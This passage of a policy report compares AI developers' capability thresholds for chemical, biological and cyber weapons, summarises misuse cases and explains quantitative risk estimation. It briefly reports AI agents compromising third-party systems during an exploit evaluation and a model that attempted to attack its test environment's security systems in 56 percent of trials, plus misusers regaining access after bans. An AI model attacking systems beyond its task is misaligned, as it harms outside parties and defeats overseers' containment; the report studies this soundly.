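Meta's framework of the same year covered chemical and biological weapons and started from catastrophic outcomes. It classed a model as critical risk if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios, and as high risk if the model would give significant uplift but not enable the whole scenario.

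xAI's 2025 framework relied more on how the released system behaved. One of its criteria was that the system should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. This is more precise than anything in the other companies' definitions, but it measures safeguards and not capability. A weak model and a very dangerous one could both meet it if they refused equally often.

Anterola and colleagues note that only nine of the twelve company policies METR compared in 2025 contained capability thresholds.

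### How the definitions compare

The table sets out the current definitions from Anthropic and Google, and OpenAI's from April 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Baseline | Weapons | How much help | How much harm | Must the model act without people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | Known chemical and biological | Significant help to make or obtain, and deploy | Serious potential for catastrophe | No |
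| Anthropic, CB-2 | A well-resourced team | Best AI models of 2023 | Novel chemical and biological | Replaces a world-leading specialist, from design to deployment | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | No |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Tools available in 2021 | Known chemical and biological | Meaningful assistance that enables them to create the threat | No separate minimum | No |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work | Not stated | Novel, if an expert uses the model | Enables an expert to develop the threat, or completes the full cycle | "Highly dangerous", if an expert uses the model | Only to complete the full cycle |
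| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | All four CBRN kinds | Enough uplift to cause the stated harm | Additional expected harm at severe scale | No |
| Google, CBRN tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | All four CBRN kinds | Enough uplift to create a material risk of attack | Significant but not severe | No |

The baselines differ more than they appear to. OpenAI's predates ChatGPT, which appeared in late 2022, so help that any free chatbot can now give still counts towards High. A new model can therefore reach High even if it is no more useful than its competitors. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is two years later and assumes that the team already has something like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

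Google's baseline also excludes chatbots, but it has no date. Better search engines and laboratory equipment would presumably become part of it as they appeared. It is less clear whether the baseline includes biological tools that generate new designs. These are a form of generative AI, so the baseline, read literally, excludes them. If an agent ran one of these tools for a novice, all of the resulting uplift would then count, including the tool's contribution. That may be right when the danger comes from combining the agent with the tool, but another evaluator could reasonably count only what the agent added.

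A developer that sets its threshold against a fixed baseline can still consider competitors' models when it decides whether to release its own. Google does this for models that have reached a threshold. If other public models are as capable and have weaker protections, Google regards the risk added by its own release as probably low. Its release decision can therefore change as other developers release new models.

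### Why radiological and nuclear weapons have dropped out

Of these three companies, only Google still has a threshold for radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI dropped its threshold in 2025 and Anthropic dropped its own in February 2026, so METR's 2025 comparison is out of date on Anthropic's coverage.

Anthropic did not explain this omission when it announced the rewrite. One plausible reason is that a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which advice cannot replace. Radiological weapons do not need fissile material, but they would be unlikely to kill on the scale of a pandemic, so they fit poorly in policies about the very worst outcomes. Google's tracked level suits them better because it covers attacks whose harm is significant but not severe.

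Anthropic's scaling policy no longer commits the company to watching for the point at which a model becomes dangerous in the areas removed from its thresholds. Removing a weapon from a threshold does not mean that a developer will help people build it, and Anthropic has a separate usage policy for harms outside its scaling policy.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds could eventually cover them again. It applies to AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and Anthropic lists weapons development among the fields where this could threaten international security. For now, Anthropic tests for this threshold only in AI research.

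### Why the lower thresholds look alike and the upper ones do not

The lower thresholds describe much the same situation. Anterola and colleagues sort possible attackers by skill, from a person with basic scientific training to a state programme. They match CB-1, High and CBRN uplift level 1 to the person with basic training, who would make a known weapon from published knowledge. Google's definition mentions resources rather than expertise, but they think it implies a similar level of skill.

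This agreement is probably easier to reach because the weapons already exist, so a developer can ask whether a novice could now do, with a model's help, what trained people have done in the past. Even so, the companies agree only on the general idea. CB-1 requires help with deployment as well as production, while High refers only to creating the threat. Google's definition concerns the resulting harm, so it doesn't explicitly require help with either.

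Novel weapons have no past example, so developers must base their thresholds on some other sign of danger. Anthropic uses the scarcity of specialists. OpenAI uses either an expert's success with the model's help or the model's ability to complete the work alone. Google has no equivalent threshold for expert teams.

Because of these choices, the same agent could reach one threshold but not the other. An agent that helped an expert develop a novel threat, but could not replace the world-leading specialist the project also needed, might reach Critical but not CB-2. An agent that could carry out the whole laboratory process for a known weapon might also reach Critical, but it would not reach CB-2, which covers only novel weapons.

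A well-funded group that has few scientists but owns an automated laboratory fits none of the definitions well. Google's levels cover actors with low to medium resources, so a very wealthy group might fall outside them. CB-1 would cover the group if it wanted a known weapon, but if it wanted a novel one, it would lack the recent PhDs in Anthropic's example of a CB-2 team. Anterola and colleagues read the upper thresholds as also excluding state programmes, although CBRN-4 was once specifically about them.

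Anterola and colleagues add that OpenAI had not published a specific test for the Critical level, even though it presented its biological tests of GPT-5.5 as ruling that level out. Even if companies shared a definition of the upper threshold, without an agreed test each would still judge its own models by its own standard.

### The missing numbers

None of the definitions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google specifies how much a model must raise a person's chance of success to cross the threshold. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentator objects that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 percent of novices or 100 percent. If 10,000 novices tried, between one and 10,000 would succeed.

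The same commentator considers biological and chemical misuse relatively low-stakes when a company controls access to its model, because small-scale misuse would probably be noticed before a larger attack, and the company could then withdraw the model. This argument is more convincing for chemical attacks than for infectious diseases, because the first attack anyone notices with an infectious disease could already be the catastrophe.

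Anterola and colleagues argue more broadly that companies have set thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and often assess them with private tests, so outsiders can't check whether a model has crossed one. A company can then claim to meet much the same standard as its competitors while applying a weaker one, which pressures the others to weaken theirs too. They propose a common minimum standard with a shared method of measurement, and any company could adopt a stricter standard.

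Anthropic has moved away from fixed numbers. Its first policy required evaluators to use 1 percent of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities, and to leave a safety margin equivalent to making the model six times larger. Anthropic removed both requirements in 2024, explaining that specific methods can become outdated and that the science was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. It also admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence.

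Anthropic stopped naming its decisive tests in advance for a similar reason. A test chosen a year earlier might miss a new danger, or it might be so easy that even a harmless model would pass it. Anthropic still says that it can't specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges a drawback of this flexibility, which is that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

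Google similarly expects its judgements to involve some subjective analysis, because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. It also wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, so that they do not hold back innovation more than necessary.

The critics' own work gives these explanations some support. When Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical minimum for biological weapons, they found too little evidence to defend one. They could produce an illustrative figure for cyber attacks, which happen often enough to provide data, but for biology they could only identify what was missing.

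Still, the developers' reasons apply better to test scores than to thresholds. A statement of how much risk is too much can outlast a benchmark, which may become obsolete in a few months. The Carnegie Endowment's figure of a 10 percent chance of success for a novice shows that such a statement is possible. Anthropic moved partly in this direction when it added a rough budget, a rough number of specialists and a baseline year to CB-2.

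If a threshold specified a number, such as giving a novice a 10 percent chance of making a weapon, evaluators would know what to estimate, even though no company could measure it directly. Without a number, evaluators can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

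## How conventional weapons and cyber weapons are treated

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no capability thresholds for firearms, ordinary explosives, drones or missiles. For these weapons, they rely mainly on usage policies, which customers accept when they open an account, and they can close the accounts of people who break them. OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyber weapons. Anthropic does not, but it still restricts what its strongest models will do.

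### Why conventional weapons have no threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explains most clearly why some capabilities get thresholds and others don't. OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria. Four closely match the Frontier Model Forum's features of a risk that needs special treatment, such as severe harm and an outcome that existing tools could not produce. The fifth is that tests can measure the capability. The ability to explain how to make a pistol would fail at least two criteria, because one pistol can't kill thousands of people and people made pistols long before AI.

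Missiles and drone swarms are harder to exclude from the thresholds. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if a particular group could not have achieved it before, or not as cheaply. If an armed group could build a guided missile only with a model's help, that might meet the criterion. However, the group would still need factories, fuel and explosives, and a single conventional missile would rarely kill thousands of people.

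The law is probably also a reason developers treat conventional weapons differently. International treaties ban biological and chemical weapons, but states can lawfully make, buy and use conventional ones. A developer therefore has to consider who is building a missile and for whom. Usage policies and contracts can distinguish between customers, but a capability threshold can't, because the model has the same abilities whoever uses it.

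Formal testing may expand to cover conventional weapons. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) announced new evaluations of conventional weapons development and of tactical targeting, such as locating people from fragments of information. Anthropic's models were making consistent progress on these simulated tasks. But Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for these capabilities, so a high score does not by itself require stronger safeguards. Google limits the misuse section of its framework to CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, but says it keeps looking for other areas of severe risk.

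### What the usage rules forbid

The three companies' rules for ordinary customers differ mostly in how directly they mention weapons. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 forbids customers to design, produce or modify weapons or to acquire them illegally, and specifically names high-yield explosives alongside CBRN weapons. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids developing, procuring or using weapons, and explicitly includes conventional weapons. Google's general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, last revised in December 2024, bans helping with terrorism, violent extremism and illegal activity, including instructions for getting illegal or regulated goods, but has no general clause against designing weapons.

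A licensed gunmaker can legally develop a new hunting rifle. Using AI to help would break Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules on a literal reading, but it would not obviously break Google's general policy.

These rules cover far more than the capability thresholds do, since they apply to a single weapon and to a model of any ability. They also require less of the developer before release, because a company has to notice when someone asks for help with a rifle but doesn't have to show beforehand that its model is incapable of helping.

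### Six cases from September 2026

Anthropic's report describes six groups or individuals whose accounts it closed for work connected with conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. Four used Claude to write software or documents for weapons, and the other two used it for purchasing or intelligence.

The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and another family of missiles. Its members used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in place of human software engineers. They ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research, and a third checking the first one's work. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed. Anthropic found no evidence that they had fielded a working weapon.

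A small, apparently freelance team in Russia wrote software for a swarm of attack drones. The team tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. It designed the drones to choose targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. The team claimed to have state funding, which Anthropic could not verify.

One Chinese user wanted help with a weapon for intercepting torpedoes. Claude drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages, then played a hostile reviewer so that the user could improve the next draft. Another user, whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military research institutions, built software for planning attacks on air defences and, partway through, changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

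The remaining two cases involved procurement and intelligence gathering rather than weapons design. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers of dual-use goods and write the paperwork. In briefings, the manager described the work as a way to evade European trade controls. A user in China compiled intelligence on directed-energy weapons, which use concentrated energy such as microwaves, and on the companies that supply their parts.

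Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to these users and shared information about several of the cases with other companies or public bodies. It also used what it learned to improve its safeguards, and launched new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. These classifiers are separate models that score requests or answers and can block prohibited ones.

The people building weapons already had expertise and hardware. They mostly needed programmers and writers, and Claude did that work. Thresholds modelled on CB-1 or CB-2 would have missed them, because CB-1 concerns people with basic technical training and CB-2 concerns replacing a world-leading specialist, which they did not need Claude to do.

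Account bans have limits. Claude's safeguards blocked many, but not all, of the Yemeni group's requests, and by the time Anthropic closed the accounts, the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude. The user planning attacks on air defences was also running another model on an internal network. In one of the biological cases in the same report, the operator regained access within days. Purchasing is especially hard to police because a hospital's request for a price quotation looks much like an arms manufacturer's.

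It is hard to tell from these cases how much Claude advanced any of the weapons. Anthropic saw the conversations but only part of the wider programmes, and it chose the cases because they were notable. Outsiders also have to rely on Anthropic's judgement of who the users were. The cases do show that people with real weapons projects found current models useful enough to keep coming back, even though the models often refused.

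### Exceptions for armed forces

A government customer can negotiate different rules. In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions to its usage policy that allowed selected agencies to use Claude to analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, for example to look for signs of an approaching military attack. Anthropic kept its bans on designing weapons and on malicious cyber operations for these agencies.

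Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited all military and warfare uses. The company then dropped that wording but kept the ban on developing weapons. In December 2024 it partnered with Anduril, an American arms company, to improve defences against drones. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. That summer the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

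By early 2026, the department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department declared the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged that decision in court. OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks and said its agreement contained limits on the same two uses.

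Over these two years, the companies moved from broad promises about military work to narrower limits on particular uses. Among the cases of September 2026, the Russian drone swarm crossed one of those limits, because it was meant to attack people without a human decision. Anthropic had refused to support that use even for US forces. The torpedo proposal was within the limits. It was the sort of document that defence contractors everywhere write, and the main objection was to the navy it would serve.

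### Cyber thresholds

Cyber abilities also have legitimate uses, because network defenders need to find the same flaws attackers exploit. But a cyber attack can cause widespread damage, and an AI agent can carry it out without a laboratory or factory. OpenAI and Google therefore set thresholds for cyber attacks as well as for CBRN weapons.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. In a later post, OpenAI also counted meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. This seems broader because people could still be doing much of the work.

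A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. A model that broke into a small shop's outdated website unaided would be some evidence for High. To reach Critical, it would have to carry out comparable break-ins on many fully updated systems that governments or industries depend on.

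OpenAI can define both of its cyber security levels largely by what the model does, because an agent can often carry out the attack itself. Its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons instead refer to a novice or an expert, so OpenAI must first estimate what that person could do with the model's advice.

Google has one cyber threshold, cyber uplift level 1, which a model reaches if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The baseline is a world without generative AI, as it is for CBRN weapons. Unlike the CBRN definition, the cyber definition does not specify the attackers' resources, and Google has no lower tracked level for cyber. Google recommends the same security for model weights at this level as at CBRN uplift level 1, but for different reasons. It accepts that powerful states might want to steal a model with strong cyber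 abilities, but expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. For CBRN weapons, it considers some defences hard to build, but thinks the people who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the model.

The version of Anthropic's scaling policy that took effect in July 2026 has no cyber threshold. The company still has safeguards that greatly reduce the ability of its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, to perform harmful cyber tasks, and it reported finding no malicious cyber activity on them. Its customers may therefore face restrictions much like those at a company with a threshold, but Anthropic has not said in advance what level of cyber ability would oblige it to impose them.

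Anthropic also questions the focus on software exploits. It considers AI that speeds up every part of an attack, from choosing victims to sorting stolen data, the greater danger. In one case in its report, criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. OpenAI's High threshold covers this kind of automation, but a model could be very useful for such crimes without the zero-day ability in the first part of the Critical definition.

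### How Astra reached Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cyber security. Six months later it was testing Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra's cyber capabilities were Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests.

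At that point, OpenAI had only been unable to rule out that the model met the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that it did, making Astra the first model the company had placed at Critical in cyber security. OpenAI based this on automated benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

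In the expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and combined them into working attacks. These strong results closely match the first part of the definition. However, the definition requires success against "many" critical systems. In its announcement, OpenAI described only these two targets in any detail and did not say how many would be enough.

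The decision also tested OpenAI's commitment, in its 2025 framework, to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after another of its models was involved in a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

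OpenAI therefore slowed development but did not stop all of it. Whether this met the commitment depends on whether the new controls were good enough for a Critical model, a standard the 2025 framework had not defined. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra.

### Who gets the strongest cyber abilities

OpenAI released Astra widely but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The company planned to widen access to them through Daybreak, its trusted access programme, which gives vetted users capabilities that are blocked for the general public. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, and Daybreak Red is a higher tier for authorised work that includes developing attacks.

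OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and added classifiers and monitoring to deal with those it fails to refuse. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These protections can interrupt harmless work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), ChatGPT users may be asked to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface will stop.

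How much help a user gets can depend more on which version of a model they can access than on the model's underlying ability. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes a specialised version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI offered only through Daybreak Red. The specialised version completed 95 percent of a set of sensitive requests, while GPT-5.6 with its ordinary safeguards completed 1.5 percent. OpenAI gave the specialised version and GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating, High.

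In November 2026, two months after its first Critical finding, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, which it also rated Critical. The release gave some customers abilities that OpenAI withheld from the public. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that selected Daybreak Red customers received the model first and that all approved customers in that tier were due to get it within weeks.

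This helps defenders only if the vetting works and approved customers protect their accounts. Anthropic described a criminal operation in which attackers used an AI service for about three weeks with a key stolen from a company. Vetting the company would not have revealed who was using its key.

### Why cyber ability is easier to measure

Evaluators can run most of a cyber attack safely because they can build a copy of the target. For example, they might set up an imitation company network with a dummy file on its most protected server, then give an agent access to one ordinary office computer. If the agent reaches the file, it has completed the attack. If it fails, the evaluators can see how far it got, restore the machines and try again as many times as their resources allow.

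Biological tests have to rely on substitutes, such as laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but an exploit written in a cyber security test is already a working weapon, at least against the software version it was tested on.

The results of cyber evaluations can also be precise. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same testing system. No biological evaluation can count completed weapons in this way. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, also tested GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant, and it found two unknown flaws in software for managing the equipment that protects the power supply.

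A model can score low on a cyber test because its safeguards make it refuse the tasks, so a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability. On one test of remote attacks, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95 percent of the tasks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue completed none because it refused them all. A model with a high score may not do as well in a real attack if the simulated network has no staff watching for intruders.

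Realistic cyber tests also create a risk, because an agent with working attack tools may use them outside the test. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents compromised third-party systems while taking a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym. OpenAI later used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned problem. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests that imitated the original conditions, and Astra never did.

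## Estimating how much harm a capability adds

Google defines its CBRN threshold by additional expected harm, so it has to estimate that harm, at least roughly. Anthropic and OpenAI make a similar judgement less openly when they decide that a model's help is "significant" or "meaningful". The usual formula has three parts:

Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

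The harm an AI model adds is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten groups a year try to make and use a weapon, each has a 0.0004 chance of succeeding, and a success would kill 10,000 people. Expected harm would be 40 deaths a year, although in almost every year nobody would die. If a model raised each group's chance of success to 0.0016 and changed nothing else, expected harm would be 160 deaths a year, so the model would add 120.

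Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the increase in absolute terms, as this example does. They point out that 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks, so a fourfold increase means little unless we know the starting level. A one-year time limit suits a company's planning, but it could leave out the harm from a biological weapon altogether, because the weapon may take several years to develop.

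### Multiplying the stages

Nobody can observe a figure like 0.0004 directly, so analysts estimate it from the stages of an attempt. The table uses the five stages described earlier, again with invented numbers.

| Stage | Without the model | Model improves planning | Model improves production and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Obtaining materials and equipment | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
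| Production | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Preparation for use | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Delivery | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Whole attempt | 0.0004 | 0.00072 | 0.0016 |

Without the model, one attempt in 2,500 succeeds. A model that makes good planning almost certain multiplies the overall chance of success by 1.8. A model that doesn't improve planning but doubles the chance of success at both production and preparation multiplies the overall chance by 4.

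Planning starts at 0.5, so perfect planning could only double the result, whereas production starts at 0.1 and could in principle multiply it by ten. The common view that advice matters less than hands-on skill rests on this arithmetic, and so depends on the starting figures. If only one group in 100 could plan a workable attack without help, a model that raised that probability to 0.9 would multiply the risk by 90.

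Each figure is the chance that a group completes a stage, given that it has completed the earlier ones. Suppose half of all groups are competent and have a 0.4 chance at both production and preparation, while the other half have no chance at either. The average chance at each stage is 0.2, and multiplying the two averages gives 0.04. The correct answer is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, because only competent groups get through production, and they have a 0.4 chance at preparation.

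Anterola and colleagues deal with this in their biological model by estimating the chance of success at each stage separately for each type of attacker. A 0.2 chance of success at the production stage could be far too high for a student working alone and too low for a funded team. Separate estimates require a clear description of the attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) says developers often don't give one, and proposes that evaluators specify six things before they start: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, facilities, money and time.

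### Alternative routes and extra attempts

An attacker can complete some stages in more than one way. For example, an intruder can get into a company's network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. If each route works 10% of the time and the two are independent, both fail 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so at least one works 19% of the time. A model that opens a second route can therefore nearly double the chance of completing a stage without making the first route easier. The gain is smaller if the same obstacle, such as an alert security team, tends to block both routes.

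Anterola and colleagues think there are several ways to obtain materials for a biological weapon and several ways to deliver it, so a calculation that includes only one route would underestimate the chance of success. They admit that experts disagree about how many of these are realistic, and that the answer probably depends on the attacker.

A model can also raise the number of attempts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes in a year. AI might lead people to try attacks they would otherwise have thought were beyond them, and it might let existing attackers work faster. In the invented example, if attempts rose from 10 to 50 a year while the chance of success stayed at 0.0004, expected deaths would rise from 40 to 200, compared with 160 when each attempt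 became four times as likely to succeed.

Developers are badly placed to estimate how many people might attack and what those people want. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on potential attackers.

### Asking experts for the numbers

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI set out a full procedure for filling in the formula. Analysts choose a few representative attacks, break each into steps, and use past incidents to estimate the risk without AI. They then choose evidence of what a model can do, usually a benchmark, and ask experts what that ability would change. Finally, they combine the answers into an estimate of total risk.

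The experts have to convert test results into probabilities without data that directly link the two. They might suppose that a particular coding task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a criminal gang with that model would be to write a certain kind of malicious software. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve, which analysts can use to estimate the risk from later models without consulting the experts again.

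This procedure is called expert elicitation, and the nuclear industry has long used it for accidents too rare to estimate from past records. In the version Murray and colleagues chose, experts first make estimates alone, then discuss and revise them, and the analysts combine the revised figures. Each expert gives a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each step from these ranges and calculates the result, which produces a spread of possible totals.

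Breaking an attack into smaller steps makes each one easier to judge and to match to a test. But it also makes experts imagine a particular way of doing each step, and different experts may imagine different ways. Murray and colleagues warn that the combined estimates may therefore not describe a coherent attack.

They also tested whether a reviewer would accept false numbers. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, in a field with plenty of incident records. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller businesses. Language models took the experts' place in the other scenarios.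 The two sets of estimates compared fairly well on the shared scenario, but further rounds of discussion, which usually improve people's answers, did not improve the language models' answers.

For CBRN weapons, experts have even less evidence to work from. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, an Amazon-led study, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had specialists rate attack plans written by non-experts. The specialists gave each stage a chance of success from 0 to 100 percent and also rated the whole plan, without knowing whether the writer had used an AI model. If two ratings differed by 30 points or more, the organisers could bring in another specialist. The organisers also compared the average ratings for whole plans with how often known attempts had succeeded. But nobody carried out the plans, so no result could show that a plan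 rated at 20 percent should have been rated at 2 percent.

### A cyber estimate in dollars

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used the formula to look for minimum thresholds that all companies could share. For cyber attacks, they started from an external estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treated the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound because many crimes go unreported.

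The estimate divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the compromise of national systems. For phishing, it assumes 80 million attempts a year, a 10 percent success rate and a loss of $10,000 per success, which comes to $80 billion. It also assumes that a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would increase attempts by 20 percent and that 12 percent of the extra attempts would succeed, adding $19.2 billion. Across all ten kinds of attack, the model would add $67.9 billion in losses a year if anyone could use it through a public programming interface.

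Apart from the $500 billion total, most of the inputs are the researchers' own judgements, as they stress. They chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the split is not independent evidence. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from phishing, fraud and simple malicious software, which depend little on the capabilities that make Mythos Preview unusual. By the same method, a model that never completed a full simulated intrusion would still add about $49.9 billion in harm.

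The assumptions about advanced attacks are also shaky. Anterola and colleagues gave attacks on large companies a 60 percent chance of success because Mythos Preview had completed six of ten simulated intrusions. But when they multiplied the estimates for each stage of a similar attack, they got 8.4 percent. They note the conflict but don't resolve it. Using the lower figure would reduce this part of the estimate from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

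The total also leaves out the effect of AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added phishing, fraud and simple malware, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. However, the calculation also leaves out improvements to attacks that would have happened anyway. If the model raised the success rate of the existing 80 million phishing attempts from 10 to 12 percent, that would add another $16 billion.

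Anterola and colleagues draw only one firm conclusion from these figures, that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. Even the lowest baseline gives $13.6 billion. They took the $1 billion threshold from state laws on catastrophic risk, but California's figure refers to a single incident, while their estimate totals the harm from a year of mostly small crimes.

The proposed cyber threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. Evaluators would fix the computing budget and the number of trials in advance, because models complete more of the attack with more computing power. A model would cross the threshold if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate were above zero, which in practice requires only one success.

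OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview would both have crossed this threshold in April 2026. OpenAI applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.5, but Anthropic had no cyber threshold. A shared minimum would have required both companies to respond.

### How release changes exposure

A model adds less harm if fewer attackers can use it. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a public programming interface. The table gives their figures for a model at the level of Mythos Preview.

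| Who can use the model | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a programming interface | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users (trusted access) | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Close to 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

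The factor is the product of four terms, plus an amount for leakage. The terms are the share of attackers who gain access, how much of the model's ability these attackers can use, how fast they can use it, and the share of their misuse that escapes detection. Suppose a tenth of attackers gain access, they can use all of the model's ability but at half speed, and half of their misuse escapes detection. The product is 0.025. If leakage adds 0.01, the factor is 0.035, and better vetting alone could never bring it below 0.01.

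Trusted access has a wide range because vetting stops some attackers more easily than others. Anterola and colleagues assume that it lets in about 1 percent of low-skilled criminals but almost all state operatives, who can pose as legitimate customers. To bring the estimated harm from $67.9 billion to below $1 billion, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. A programme such as OpenAI's Daybreak might achieve that, but the factors in the table are guesses. Checking them would require data on how often false identities pass vetting, jailbreaks work and accounts are stolen. Some of these data may not be public.

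The factor of 2 for downloadable weights probably understates the difference. Zhang emphasises that a developer can't withdraw released weights or monitor what people do with them. If the model is behind a programming interface instead, the developer can restrict access the same day it discovers that it has underestimated the harm.

### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues set up the same calculation for biological weapons, measured in casualties instead of dollars, but did not fill in the numbers. In cyber security, researchers can use records of past attacks to correct a bad estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the number of attempts per year is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Expert elicitation can make the guesses more careful, but there are too few attacks to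 test them against.

They also found no biological test that was hard enough for current models, widely accepted, and broad enough to cover every stage from planning to delivery. And they found no published panel of experts that had estimated every stage against a clear baseline, using a method several companies accepted.

They could therefore only describe what a shared biological threshold might look like. Experts would estimate a range for how much a model raised the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation would combine these ranges. Stronger safeguards would apply if the top tenth of the simulated results showed, for example, that the overall chance of success had at least doubled. Most of the increase would have to come from stages that depend on materials or hands-on skill.

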